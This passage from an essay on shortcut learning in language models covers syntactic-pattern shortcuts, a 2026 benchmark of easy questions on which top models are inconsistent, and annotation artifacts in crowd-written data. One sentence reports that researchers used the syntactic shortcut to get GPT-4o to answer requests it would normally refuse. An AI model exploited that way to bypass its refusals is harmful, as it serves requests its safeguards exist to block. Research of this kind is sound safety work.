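Language models have improved since BERT, but researchers still find shortcuts in them. Chantal Shaib, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues studied one in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025). Questions about a subject often share a grammatical pattern, and a model can learn to associate the pattern with the subject. "Where is Paris located?" has the same pattern as the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a model may answer "France" to both.

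That example is weak evidence by itself, since "France" is a reasonable guess at what someone asking about Paris wants, but the training experiment is stronger. Shaib and colleagues trained models on artificial data that tied grammatical patterns to subjects, and the models became worse at answering questions about facts they had learned when a question's pattern was tied to a different subject. The researchers also found signs of this association in GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, both now well behind the best models, and used it to get GPT-4o to answer requests it would normally refuse.

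In tests, the newest models sometimes get simple questions wrong, though rarely. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a picture of a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the test can show whether a model that answers one variant also answers the others.

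The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all four variants, their average fell to 86%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. At the other extreme, one of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between the share of questions it answered correctly at least once and the share it answered correctly every time.

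Either shortcuts or occasional random mistakes could produce this kind of inconsistency. A small change to a question can remove the cue that a shortcut relies on. But a model that made random mistakes on 3% of questions would also answer all four variants correctly only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time, even with a single try at each, so the drop from about 97% to 86% doesn't require a systematic fault. A fixed shortcut should also give the same wrong answer whenever the cue misleads, so it doesn't explain well why a model would fail a question on some tries and pass it on others.

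Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text. This suggests that the models often missed relevant details in the images and so had little to reason about. The errors are not obviously a sign of shortcuts in the models' knowledge of the world.

The test also selected easy questions that models found difficult. Each original question had to be one that at least one of five earlier models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong at least once in four tries. A model that scores 86% on these questions could therefore be much more reliable in everyday use. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that models have also made significant progress on the test over the past six months. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a model that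 can prove new theorems must grasp simple things just as dependably.

### Modelling the wrong process

Supporters of the argument can also accept all the examples and reply that the pneumonia detector did model the process that produced the data, but a different part of it from the one its developers wanted. The detector learned, correctly, that scans from Mount Sinai were far more likely to show pneumonia. The hospital that took a scan is part of that process, along with the patient's lungs and the technician's metal token.

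Hans fits this description too. As far as he could observe, a person waiting for his hoof to stop determined the correct number of taps. He tracked that person's expectation, a hidden state, from movements so small that the commission had missed them. Centaur similarly used people's habits in place of the instructions.

This reply preserves premise 3, since a network that predicts by a shortcut still tracks something real, but it makes the premise less useful. Sutskever concluded that predicting text leads a system to the reality behind the text, which readers naturally take to mean lungs, planets and people's thoughts. If ward numbers and metal tokens also count, low loss guarantees only that a network tracks *some* part of that reality.

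The shortcut a model learns depends on how people made the data. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues showed this in 2018 for a set of sentence pairs written with the help of crowd workers. The workers read one sentence and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Their false sentences often used words such as "nobody" and "no". A simple program that saw only the worker's sentence, and so couldn't judge whether it followed from the first, still identified its type 67% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, because it had learned the workers' writing habits.
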